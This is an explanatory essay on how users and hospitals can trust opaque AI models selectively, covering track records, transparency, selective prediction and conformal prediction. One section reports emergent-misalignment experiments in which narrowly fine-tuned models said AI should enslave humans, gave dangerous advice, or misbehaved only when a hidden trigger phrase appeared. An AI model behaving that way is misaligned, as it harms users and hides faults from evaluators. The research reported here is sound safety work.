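# Selective trust in opaque AI models: partial transparency and auditing

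## What does it mean to trust a model selectively?

Selective trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) model is trust that varies across the model's tasks, cases or internal processes. A radiologist might rely on a program to find fractures but ignore its findings on tumours. People trust most tools selectively, and they can usually tell where a tool will fail because they have some idea of how it works. This is much harder with large AI models because they are opaque, meaning that their users, and to a great extent their developers, cannot tell why they produce the outputs they do. One philosophical argument holds that opacity rules out selective trust, so a user must either accept or reject a model as a whole.

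For example, a hospital might give its staff an assistant that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. The assistant summarises the notes of a patient's stay, checks each new prescription for dangerous interactions with the patient's other drugs, and suggests treatments. The staff can see its outputs but not how it produced them. A doctor on the ward may want to use the summaries every day and ignore the treatment suggestions. She needs some reason to think that the summaries are reliable and the suggestions are not.

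### Why a neural network is opaque

The assistant's model is a neural network, which turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The list of numbers a layer computes for a given input is called its activation. A layer with weights W, constants b, and function f turns the incoming activation a into f(Wa + b).

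Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in very many small steps so that the model's outputs come closer to the desired ones. The result may be billions of weights, none of which can be read as the rule "warn the doctor if the patient takes warfarin". An older drug interaction checker might instead hold a table of drug pairs, which a pharmacist could open to find the missing row.

Each step in the network is simple arithmetic, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people competent to understand how a machine works may fail to do so in practice, because there are too many connections and weights to go through. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes opacity about the function a network has learned from opacity about the learning process that produced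 it. A doctor considering a treatment suggestion mostly faces the first kind.

Complexity is only one reason why a person may be unable to see how a model works. Jenna Burrell, in an influential paper of 2016, distinguished three, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates for clinical systems:

- **Secrecy.** A company or a state conceals how the system works. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) discusses proprietary models of this sort and gives as its example COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.
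- **Lack of expertise.** The information is available, but the user does not have the training to interpret it.
- **Complexity.** The computation does not fit the terms in which human beings reason, whoever looks at it and however much they may see.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) takes this point from Burrell and applies it to AI governance. If the hospital's supplier published the assistant's weights, they would no longer be secret, but the doctor would not understand the model any better. She could hire a specialist, but even the specialist might be unable to explain why the assistant proposed one antibiotic over another. The specialist might instead gain partial transparency, which is some true information about how the model works but not a full account. So opacity is a relation between a model and a particular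 person, and it comes in degrees.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model for something specific, at the risk of being wrong. Reliance is the observable act of following the model's output, whatever the person's attitude to it. This distinction goes back to research on autopilots and factory control systems. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. In its account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, which shape intentions, which in turn shape behaviour such as reliance.

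A person's trust in a system can differ from their reliance on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it switched off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. If a hospital cuts its pharmacy staff, doctors will follow an AI assistant's drug interaction checks more often, but their behaviour will not show whether they trust it more.

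Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. People overrely when they follow wrong outputs and underrely when they reject right ones. Both errors are old. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course until it ran aground after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. They also cite paper mills where some operators rejected automatic controllers and put the benefits at risk. Choosing an accurate model is not enough for appropriate reliance. A doctor who accepts every output of a very good assistant will do well on average without ever distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

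Many philosophers want trust to mean something richer. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes two such accounts: Annette Baier's, in which trust is reliance on another's good will, and Russell Hardin's, in which it requires the belief that the other person's interests include one's own. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) quotes a view of Lars Hertzberg's that makes selective trust close to a contradiction. Hertzberg argues that to trust someone is to take an attitude to the person, not to hold beliefs about certain things the person does, so one cannot trust a person and still distrust them in some respects. He would class such partial confidence as reliance, a word that in this debate covers attitudes as well as acts.

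Hertzberg may well be right about friendship, but his objection doesn't apply to the hospital's question, which is about relying on a model for a purpose and doesn't assume good will. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) frames the question this way, as when it is and isn't warranted to trust an AI to do a specified thing. Hertzberg's description may still fit how some people feel. Someone who treats the assistant as a colleague may trust it in the undivided way he describes, regardless of what the evidence supports.

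### Trust as a contract

Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust relative to a contract, meaning any behaviour that someone expects the model to maintain. A contract might be to answer correctly, not to discriminate by race, or not to leak private data. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining it. A person trusts the model to that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in this respect and accept vulnerability to what it does. Trust therefore requires the person to perceive some risk.

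The contract also includes a context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and poorly on samples with rare features, even though the task is the same. Jacovi and colleagues quote the researcher Robert Hoffman, who trusted his word processor with simple documents but was confident it would crash on long ones or ones with many large images. Hoffman concluded that trust is not a single state. They reply that trust in one contract can be a single state, and that general trust is made up of many such contracts.

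Jacovi and colleagues count trust as warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring a person's trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If the doctor trusts the interaction checks because of the elegant screen design, that trust will stay the same after an engineer makes the checker worse. The trust was unwarranted from the start, even if the original checker was excellent. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports a similar idea in philosophy, where trust does not count as justified if it matches a system's abilities by luck, with no indications to support it.

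Distrust can be warranted in the same sense as trust, and *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) classifies both as either warranted or unwarranted. Warranted distrust is valuable when a model is flawed. If the doctors correctly distrust the assistant's treatment suggestions, the hospital can keep using the assistant for its summaries.

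The scheme's weak point is that someone has to state the contract, which is often hard. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several formal measures that each capture a different aspect, and no solution satisfies them all. "An accurate summary" is also hard to define, though the problem is smaller. A medical summary may contain no false sentences and still omit an important allergy.

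### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms to describe how well a person's trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between the person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely the trust distinguishes different levels of capability. Specificity is how much the trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

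Invented figures for the hospital show how these can differ. Suppose the staff use the three functions equally often, and three doctors, Ahmed, Brandt and Costa, each state how many outputs in a hundred they expect to be correct.

| Function | Correct per 100 | Ahmed expects | Brandt expects | Costa expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 95 | 80 | 82 | 95 |
| Interaction checks | 85 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
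| Treatment suggestions | 60 | 80 | 78 | 60 |

The assistant is right 80 times in 100 overall, and each doctor's trust averages 80, so all three are perfectly calibrated about the system as a whole. Ahmed's trust has no functional specificity, so he will underrate the summaries and badly overrate the treatment suggestions. Brandt ranks the functions correctly, but her trust has poor resolution because it varies by only 4 points across functions whose capability varies by 35. Only Costa could use her trust to decide which screens to double-check. A survey asking the three doctors how much they trust "the assistant" would show no difference between them.

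Lee and See also describe temporal specificity, which is how sensitive trust is to moment-to-moment changes in capability. If the laboratory's data feed goes down for an evening, the assistant will check prescriptions against old kidney values. A doctor whose trust has high temporal specificity will rely on the assistant less until the feed returns.

Calibration also applies to the confidence a model assigns to its own outputs. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80 per cent are correct.

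### Three ways to divide trust

A doctor who accepts a model's summaries but not its dosage advice divides her trust by task. This is the easiest division to put into practice because she can write it down in advance and even enforce it by switching a function off. The evidence for it is a separate record of the model's performance on each task.

Trust can also be divided more finely, by case. The doctor accepts one interaction alert and questions another, although both come from the same function. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust in a model's correctness takes this form, because the user needs to know the patterns that separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones more than its general success rate. For example, the checker may be reliable for common drugs and poor for newly licensed ones. Once someone notices such a pattern, it can become a rule, and the cases it covers can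 be treated as a small task of their own. Where nobody has found a pattern, the doctor needs a signal with each answer, such as a well-calibrated probability.

The third division is by mechanism. Here a person trusts an output because they know something about the process that produced it and judge that process sound. Lee and See list process as one basis of trust, along with performance (what the system has done so far) and purpose (whether people are using it as its designers intended). Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust intrinsic and set two conditions for it. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match what the user already regards as good reasoning. A layperson who reads a small, legible decision tree about chemotherapy gains no intrinsic trust from it because they don't know what good reasoning about chemotherapy looks like, so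 the second condition isn't met.

A full account of the model's process is not always necessary. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of requiring that a model not base a decision on the number of commas in a text. Similarly, if an engineer could establish that the interaction checker ignores the length of the medication list, the doctor would know that it avoids one bad shortcut, but almost nothing else about it. Such knowledge is useful because it may apply to inputs that nobody has tried, provided that the model handles them by the same process, whereas a record of past success covers only inputs similar to those on the record.

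### Who chooses, and on what evidence

The developer, the hospital and the doctor make different decisions about the same assistant. The developer decides which functions to ship and what to promise about them. It has white-box access, meaning it can inspect or change the model's internals. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs.

The hospital decides which functions to switch on, for which wards, and who must sign off on an output. It will often have only black-box access, and it may commission an audit, a structured investigation of a model against stated questions by someone other than its ordinary user. Jacovi and colleagues point out that when the hospital's confidence rests on test results, it is essentially trusting the test. The test has to resemble the conditions of use, and those can change. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model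 was tested on and those it receives in use. For example, an assistant that passed its trials on adult wards faces a distribution shift when it is first used in paediatrics.

The doctor decides whether to act on one answer, perhaps within a minute. She may also get an explanation of why the model produced it, such as highlighted phrases from the notes or a paragraph of reasons. The explanation helps her judge the mechanism only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that produced the output. A language model can write sensible medical reasons that played no part in its suggestion, and the doctor cannot tell from the paragraph whether they did.

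The doctor will therefore learn most of what she knows about the assistant from other people. Lee and See remark that people trust engineers more because of the education and regulation behind the role than because of any individual's ability. Jacovi and colleagues accept that an expert's opinion can give non-experts grounds to trust a model, but they class trust based on the developer's reputation as trust between people, by proxy. When the doctor follows an interaction alert, she may be relying mainly on whoever at the hospital decided that the checks were good enough to switch on.

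## Does opacity force a user to accept or reject a model whole?

The case for accepting or rejecting an opaque model as a whole runs as follows:

1. One set of weights produces all of the model's behaviours.
2. The model is opaque, so a user cannot tell which process inside it produced a given output.
3. A user has grounds for trusting one behaviour apart from the rest only if she can tell that a sound process of its own produces it.
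4. Therefore the user has no grounds for trusting one behaviour apart from the rest, and must accept or reject the model whole.

The conclusion does not follow without line 3, though an informal version of the argument might leave it out. A doctor who cannot see how the hospital's assistant writes its summaries lacks one kind of evidence about them, but she lacks all evidence only if no other kind counts.

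Philosophers of science have debated a similar argument about computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, trace it to the assumption that a person is justified in believing a result only if they can check every step behind it. Nobody can check every step of a large simulation, so a sceptic infers that nobody is justified in believing its results.

The sceptic wants people to reject the results, whereas the all-or-nothing argument also lets them accept the whole model. The obvious reason to accept it is that most of its outputs so far were correct. But if that record can justify using the assistant as a whole, the same outputs sorted by function can justify using the summaries, which were correct far more often than the treatment suggestions. Someone who rejects this breakdown as evidence has no obvious reason to accept the overall record. The all-or-nothing argument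 therefore tends to become general scepticism, unless the functions are so closely linked that sorting the outputs would mislead.

### Does one set of weights mean one process?

Programmers usually divide conventional software into modules, each with its own job. Julian Newman, whom Durán and Formanek discuss, argues that well-designed software is not opaque because this structure helps people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also involves hiding things on purpose. A programmer who calls a ready-made function does not see how the machine carries it out.

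Neural networks don't have clearly separate modules. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) describes the groups of neurons in an image classifier as only fuzzily modular, so engineers who find a fault have trouble telling which part to change. They typically retrain the network instead. Even hand-written programs can become less modular. Climate models, for example, accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in theory.

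Still, a single set of weights can support more than one process. When a layer replaces a negative sum with zero, the weights that multiply that zero add nothing to the next layer, so two inputs can pass through the same network and depend on largely different weights. The assistant's summaries and treatment suggestions might have little in common inside the model or share nearly everything, and knowing that they come from the same set of weights doesn't show which.

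### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that distant behaviours can be linked comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They further trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security flaw that the user was not warned about.

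The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In some it said that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. Across all the models tested, the rate was as high as 50 per cent.

Their control experiments show that the spread depends on more than the flawed code. A model they trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and a model they trained on insecure code mostly did not either if the users in its training data had asked for that code for a computer security class. In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers mainly when that phrase was present, so someone who tested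 it without the phrase could have found it normal.

Later work produced the effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models, some much smaller than GPT-4o, on bad medical advice, among other things. The models gave misaligned answers to general questions in up to 40 per cent of cases. A hospital that retrained its assistant on poor treatment advice might therefore damage functions that nobody meant to change.

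These experiments show that a fault in one task can spread to others, but not that every fault does. The researchers deliberately trained the models on bad examples, and an ordinary error, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, may have no effect on other tasks. Even in the models where the fault spread, most answers to the selected questions were usually still acceptable.

### How much one failure should count against another function

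If two functions may share a flaw, a failure in one is evidence about the other, and we can calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the assistant has a flaw that affects both its treatment suggestions and its summaries, such as a tendency to overlook the word "not" in patients' notes. Each function has an 80 per cent chance of failing a trial if the assistant has the flaw and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't. Once we know whether the flaw is present, the result of one trial doesn't change the probability of failure in another.

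Before any trial, the chance that the summaries will fail is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0875, or 8.75 per cent.

The hospital tests the treatment suggestions first, and they fail. The probability that both functions fail is 0.05 × 0.80² + 0.95 × 0.05², or about 0.0344. Dividing this by 0.0875, the probability that the treatment suggestions fail, gives a new chance of about 39 per cent that the summaries will fail. If the treatment suggestions had passed, that chance would have dropped to about 5.8 per cent.

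The hospital can then test the summaries directly. The table also shows what happens if they pass one trial, and then a second, after the treatment suggestions have failed.

| Results so far | Probability of the shared flaw | Chance that the summaries fail their next trial |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 5% | 8.75% |
| Treatment suggestions passed | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Treatment suggestions failed | 45.7% | 39.3% |
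| Treatment suggestions failed, summaries passed once | 15.1% | 16.3% |
| Treatment suggestions failed, summaries passed twice | 3.6% | 7.7% |

The failure multiplies the risk for the summaries by about four and a half, while a pass reduces it by only a third, because the flaw was unlikely to begin with and a function without it usually passes. A hospital would be wrong to ignore the failure or to reject the summaries permanently because of it. If the summaries then pass two trials of their own, their risk falls slightly below where it started.

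All of this depends on the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent, which the hospital would have to guess. If the functions shared no flaw and had no other link, the hospital could learn nothing about the summaries from the failure of the treatment suggestions. Opacity makes the two figures harder to guess, because the hospital can't look inside the model to see what the functions have in common.

### Trust from a track record

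The calculation uses only trial results and an estimate of how the functions are linked, so no one needs to know which process produced a given summary. This conflicts with the claim in line 3 of the argument that only knowledge of the process can justify selective trust.

Computational reliabilism is the most developed philosophical defence of trust without such knowledge. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations. They argue that nobody can survey the computation, so evidence of its reliability has to come from outside it. They name four sources: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge.

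Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medical AI. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, group the evidence under three "reliability indicators": technical performance, including how engineers collected the data and tested the system; the scientific knowledge that went into the system; and the scrutiny its results receive from other scientists, regulators and users.

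Their example also shows how outside scrutiny can produce selective trust. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for possible drugs, helped researchers identify the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in certain groups of patients. The researchers agreed and advised caution for those patients. People could then act on the suggestion for a narrower range of patients without rejecting it or the system.

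Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's inner workings, is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients often check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually come to trust the device. Shen considers black-box access both necessary and sufficient for trust, as long as a person can run the model at will.

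Shen proposes that people collect "behaviour certificates", which can be any evidence about how a model behaves, from test results to mathematical proofs. A person then estimates the probability that the model will fulfil a particular contract, given the certificates:

P(model succeeds on the contract | certificates).

A user can assign the same model a high probability of fulfilling one contract and a low probability of fulfilling another. Shen warns that performance on one task may have little bearing on performance on others. The hospital therefore has reason to test the assistant's functions separately and not to treat good summaries as evidence of good treatment advice.

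Durán (2026) argues in *Beyond Transparency* that high predictive accuracy doesn't establish that a model's outputs have scientific value. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminal or non-criminal from photographs of their faces. They used more than 1,850 photographs and reported accuracy of about 95 per cent. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the pictures. Durán still considers the network unreliable. He observes that Ptolemy's model of the heavens also predicted well but was fundamentally wrong about how the planets move.

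A doctor cannot tell from computational reliabilism alone when to rely on a model. Under its usual definition, a system is reliable if it produces good outputs most of the time. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge the difficulty with the example of a diagnostic system that misses one patient's cancer. The system may still count as reliable overall, but it is unclear whether physicians are entitled to carry on as before. If the hospital applied the definition to its assistant as a whole, it would get one verdict for all three functions. To trust the assistant selectively, the hospital has to gather evidence for each function, and often for smaller groups of cases.

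### Where does a track record stop applying?

A defender of the all-or-nothing argument can reply that a track record always applies to some class of inputs, and the user of an opaque model can't see where that class ends. Suppose the interaction checker was right in 85% of test cases, and an 80-year-old patient with kidney disease is now prescribed a newly licensed drug. The checker may have been right 90% of the time for patients over 75 but only 55% of the time for new drugs. Perhaps no patient in the trial was old, had kidney disease and took this drug. The patient belongs to several classes with different accuracy figures, and the doctor needs to know which figure to use.

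Philosophers of probability call this the reference-class problem. It also affects transparent systems, but their users can often rule out some of the classes. A pharmacist with the older checker's table of drug pairs can see that it has no column for age, so the success rate for older patients is irrelevant. With an opaque checker, she doesn't know which features of a case affect the output.

Creel describes an example from Google's DeepDream project. Researchers had trained a network to recognise objects, including dumbbells, and then used it to generate images of what it associated with each label. The generated dumbbells had pieces of arm attached. The network had apparently learned from photographs of people lifting dumbbells, and the arm helped it to classify them. It therefore recognised a narrower class of objects than the researchers had intended, and might miss a dumbbell lying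 on the floor. Creel thinks the researchers would probably not have discovered this from the pattern of correct answers alone.

Shen's framework partly allows for the difficulty. People can estimate the model's performance directly if they can specify the contract and have many independent samples of the relevant inputs. Otherwise, they have to infer it from other tasks and data, with much less certainty. Shen also accepts that interpretability may require less data and can help when the contract is vague. His claim that running the model is sufficient for trust is therefore most convincing where people know what they want to test and can get enough examples of it.

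The reference-class problem seriously limits selective trust, but it doesn't favour accepting or rejecting the whole model. Trust in the whole model also depends on a class of past cases, and that class is much more mixed. If a doctor cannot be sure that the checker's record covers a new drug, she has even less reason to apply the assistant's overall score of 80 in 100 to that drug.

### Three kinds of transparency

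A track record leaves it uncertain which borderline cases belong to the class, so some knowledge of how the model works could still help. Creel distinguishes three kinds of this knowledge and argues that a person can have any one without the others. Each would weaken a different part of the all-or-nothing argument.

**Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules a system uses to turn inputs into outputs. If a pharmacist learned that the checker issues a warning whenever two drugs depend on the same liver enzyme, she would know what kind of process produced a warning, contrary to line 2 of the argument, and could predict which drugs the checker might miss.

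Even a little functional transparency may be useful. Creel discusses LIME, a program that explains individual outputs of another model. It fits a simple model to the original's behaviour around one case and lists the few factors that mattered most, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. The list might reveal a strange correlation, like toe injuries being an important sign of short-sightedness. But the original model does not use a short list of symptoms to reach its diagnosis, so LIME does little to help engineers find faults in the original's internal workings.

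**Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the program's code carries out the algorithm, including how the parts work together. It is relevant to the shared weights in line 1. An engineer who knew which parts of the assistant contributed to its summaries and which to its treatment suggestions could judge whether one flaw was likely to affect both. She could then replace the guessed 5 per cent in the calculation above with a better figure.

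This kind of transparency is hard to obtain for a large network. Given the input and the weights, an engineer can in principle trace every neuron's response, but Creel points out that the engineer would still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Tracing one output also would not reveal how the model treats all other inputs.

**Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. Creel gives the example of telescopes carried by balloons, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and corrupt the results. Inspecting the code would not reveal the problem. In the hospital, a doctor who learns that an alert was based on old kidney values can set it aside and keep using the checker. She knows something about how this output was produced, even if she doesn't understand the network, so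 line 2 is too strong. Creel also counts the DeepDream images as a gain in run transparency, because the researchers learned something about the training data from them.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency tools can give users a reason to trust a model. Another program usually produces the heat map or decision tree meant to explain the model, and the user may have no better reason to trust that program than the model itself. Explaining the second program with a third would raise the same problem again. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress.

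The objection is a good reason not to accept an explanation without checking it, but a weaker reason to give up on explanations, because reliabilism can also be applied to explanation tools. Engineers can test such a tool on models whose workings they already know and count how often it is right. The resulting record has limits, as any instrument's does.

### Using a model where its limits are unknown

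People can sometimes use an opaque model without knowing exactly where it fails, provided they can check its results in another way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* argues that astronomers should trust machine learning to reconstruct images from radio telescopes only where other methods provide independent checks, and that in such cases they have little need for an explanation of the model. In *Establishing trust in automated reasoning*, Hinsen (2023) regards AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes as unreliable on their own but very useful when scientists test them by experiment.

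Some tasks are easier to check than others, even within one program. Hinsen, unlike Creel, calls software "transparent" if a user can readily observe its behaviour, and he notes that the term strictly describes a task, not a whole program. A person typing in a word processor sees at once whether the right letter has appeared, but may not notice an error after changing the page layout. Similarly, a doctor can compare a model's summary with the patient's notes, but she has no such quick check for a treatment suggestion, because its effect may take weeks to appear and may be hard to separate from the course of the disease.

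Opacity therefore doesn't force the hospital to accept or reject its assistant whole. The hospital can use the evidence it has to allow the summaries and switch off the treatment suggestions. But because the model is opaque, the hospital has to depend more on testing, and to test again when the patients or the model change. If one function fails badly, the hospital should recheck the others before relying on them as much as it did. A doctor should treat the assistant's answer as unproven for a patient unlike any in the trials, however well the assistant has done with other patients.

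## Can outputs alone show which cases to trust?

A hospital with only black-box access cannot see why its assistant gives an answer, but it may still be able to tell which answers are likely to be right. The usual method is selective prediction, in which a model gives a score with each answer and people accept only the answers with high scores. The idea dates from the 1950s, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, were among the first to apply it to deep neural networks. The hospital could use it for the interaction checker in four steps:

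1. Engineers run the checker on held-out data, meaning past prescriptions that played no part in its training and for which pharmacists have established the correct verdict.
2. They sort the checker's verdicts by score. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to its own verdict.
3. They set a threshold, choosing the lowest score at which the verdicts above it are wrong rarely enough for the hospital.
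4. In daily use, doctors act on verdicts that reach the threshold, and a pharmacist decides the other cases.

Coverage is the share of cases in which the hospital accepts the model's answer. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the hospital accepts A answers out of N, and E of the accepted answers are wrong, then

coverage = A / N and selective risk = E / A.

Suppose the checker is again 85 per cent accurate, making 150 errors in 1,000 prescriptions, and has a selective risk of 4 per cent at 70 per cent coverage.

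| | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts the hospital accepts | 700 | 28 | 4% |
| Cases for the pharmacist | 300 | 122 | 40.7% |
| All cases | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

If the score were unrelated to correctness, about 105 of the 700 accepted verdicts would be wrong, instead of 28. A perfect score would leave no errors, because it would rank all 850 correct verdicts first. With such a ranking, a model that is right in 85 per cent of cases could in principle make no errors at any coverage up to 85 per cent. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare selective classifiers with this ideal in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

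The benefit to patients also depends on the pharmacist. The checker makes 122 errors on the 300 remaining cases, so her review helps only if she makes fewer. If she makes 30, total errors fall from 150 to 58. But these cases may be hard for her too, and she will spend time on 178 that the checker got right.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful score. A checker that gave every verdict a probability of 85 per cent would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its errors from its correct verdicts. Rabanser and Papernot show that common methods of calibrating a finished model have little effect on selective prediction. These methods rescale the scores but rarely change the order of the cases, so the hospital would accept almost the same 700 verdicts. A better ranking requires a score that uses more information about each case.

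The early results on images were good. Geifman and El-Yaniv took a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 93.5 per cent accuracy, and set a threshold for a target error rate of 1 per cent. On new photographs from the same collection, the threshold accepted 79 per cent of the network's answers, and 0.92 per cent of those were wrong.

### What does a test without failures prove?

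The 4 per cent in the example is an estimate from a sample. If the hospital had fixed its threshold before testing, 28 errors in 700 verdicts would put the true selective risk below about 5.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers who try several thresholds on the same data and keep the best need stronger evidence, and Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure corrects for the repeated tries.

The calculation is simplest when a test finds no failures at all. If a model fails at a rate b, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95 per cent bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

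(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that passes 300 tests without a failure has a failure rate below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the hospital would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

This bound applies only to inputs like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same way in use as in testing. The tests must also be independent, which 300 prescriptions for the same ten patients would not be. If only 10 of the 300 prescriptions involved newly licensed drugs, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26 per cent on the failure rate for those drugs, which is too weak to be much use. Deciding separately whether to trust the model on each kind of case therefore requires more test cases.

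### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold ignores the abilities of the person who receives the remaining cases. A pharmacist might be excellent on kidney disease but know little about a new cancer drug. In learning to defer, engineers use records of both the model's and human experts' decisions to train the system to choose who should handle each case. The system might send the pharmacist a kidney case even when the checker's score is high, because she is more reliable than the checker. It might keep the cancer case despite a low score if she would probably do worse.

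*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested this on photographs in 100 classes. The researchers simulated an expert who was right 94 per cent of the time on some classes and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 of the classes, their method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one based on confidence scores. Outside that range, the two methods were about equally accurate. A real pharmacist's strengths are less clear-cut, and the hospital would need many of her past decisions to estimate them.

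*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns both which expert should receive a case and what information to send with it, taking into account the cost of each. The hospital's system might, for example, send one case to a kidney specialist with recent blood results and another to a pharmacist without them.

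### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the checker grades each combination of drugs as safe, risky or dangerous. The hospital takes 999 past cases with known grades and records the probability that the checker assigned to the correct grade in each. It ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 900th as a cut-off. For a new prescription, the hospital lists every grade whose probability reaches the cut-off, so the result might be "risky or dangerous".

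If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the probability the model assigns to its correct grade is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. So there is a 90 per cent chance that it falls in the top 900, in which case the list contains the correct grade. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists, and a list of all three grades gives the doctor no information.

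Statisticians also call this guarantee "coverage", meaning how often the set contains the right answer, not how often the hospital accepts one. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the guarantee holds for any sample size and any distribution of data, but only on average. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 prescriptions involve common drugs and 100 involve new ones. If the set contains the correct grade in 855 of the common cases (95 per cent) and 45 of the new ones (45 per cent), the overall figure is still 90 per cent. A doctor who applied that figure to a patient on a new drug would be badly misled.

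A guarantee for each individual case would solve this, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give an exact one without assumptions about how the data are distributed. The hospital may have no past case exactly like this patient, and it cannot use its other records to rule out an unusual failure for this patient. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) reaches the same impossibility result by a different mathematical argument.

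*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives procedures for obtaining guarantees for large groups, so the hospital could calibrate separately for new drugs once it had enough cases. The doctor would then have a guarantee about new drugs in general, but still not about her patient.

A different average can mislead people when engineers use conformal methods to decide whether a model should answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods control the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer, which differs from the error rate among the answers people see. In the worked example, the model answers 700 of 1,000 questions and gets 28 wrong, so the first figure is 2.8 per cent and the second is 4 per cent. The difference can be much larger. If a model answered only 50 of 1,000 questions and got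 25 wrong, the first figure would be 2.5 per cent and the second would be 50 per cent.

### Hybrid systems

A hybrid system gives some cases to a model that people can read and the rest to a black box. For the hospital, the readable model might be a rule that issues a warning whenever a prescription combines warfarin with a drug on a fixed list. A pharmacist can check the list, and the neural network handles only the prescriptions the rule doesn't cover.

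*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) starts with an existing black box and trains an interpretable model, such as a set of rules, to decide some of the cases in its place. Transparency here is the share of cases that the interpretable model decides, from 0 for a pure black box to 1 for a fully interpretable system. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) uses the same measure to study the trade-off between transparency and accuracy. Engineers can require, say, that interpretable rules decide at least 60 per cent of cases, then look for the most accurate system that meets the requirement.

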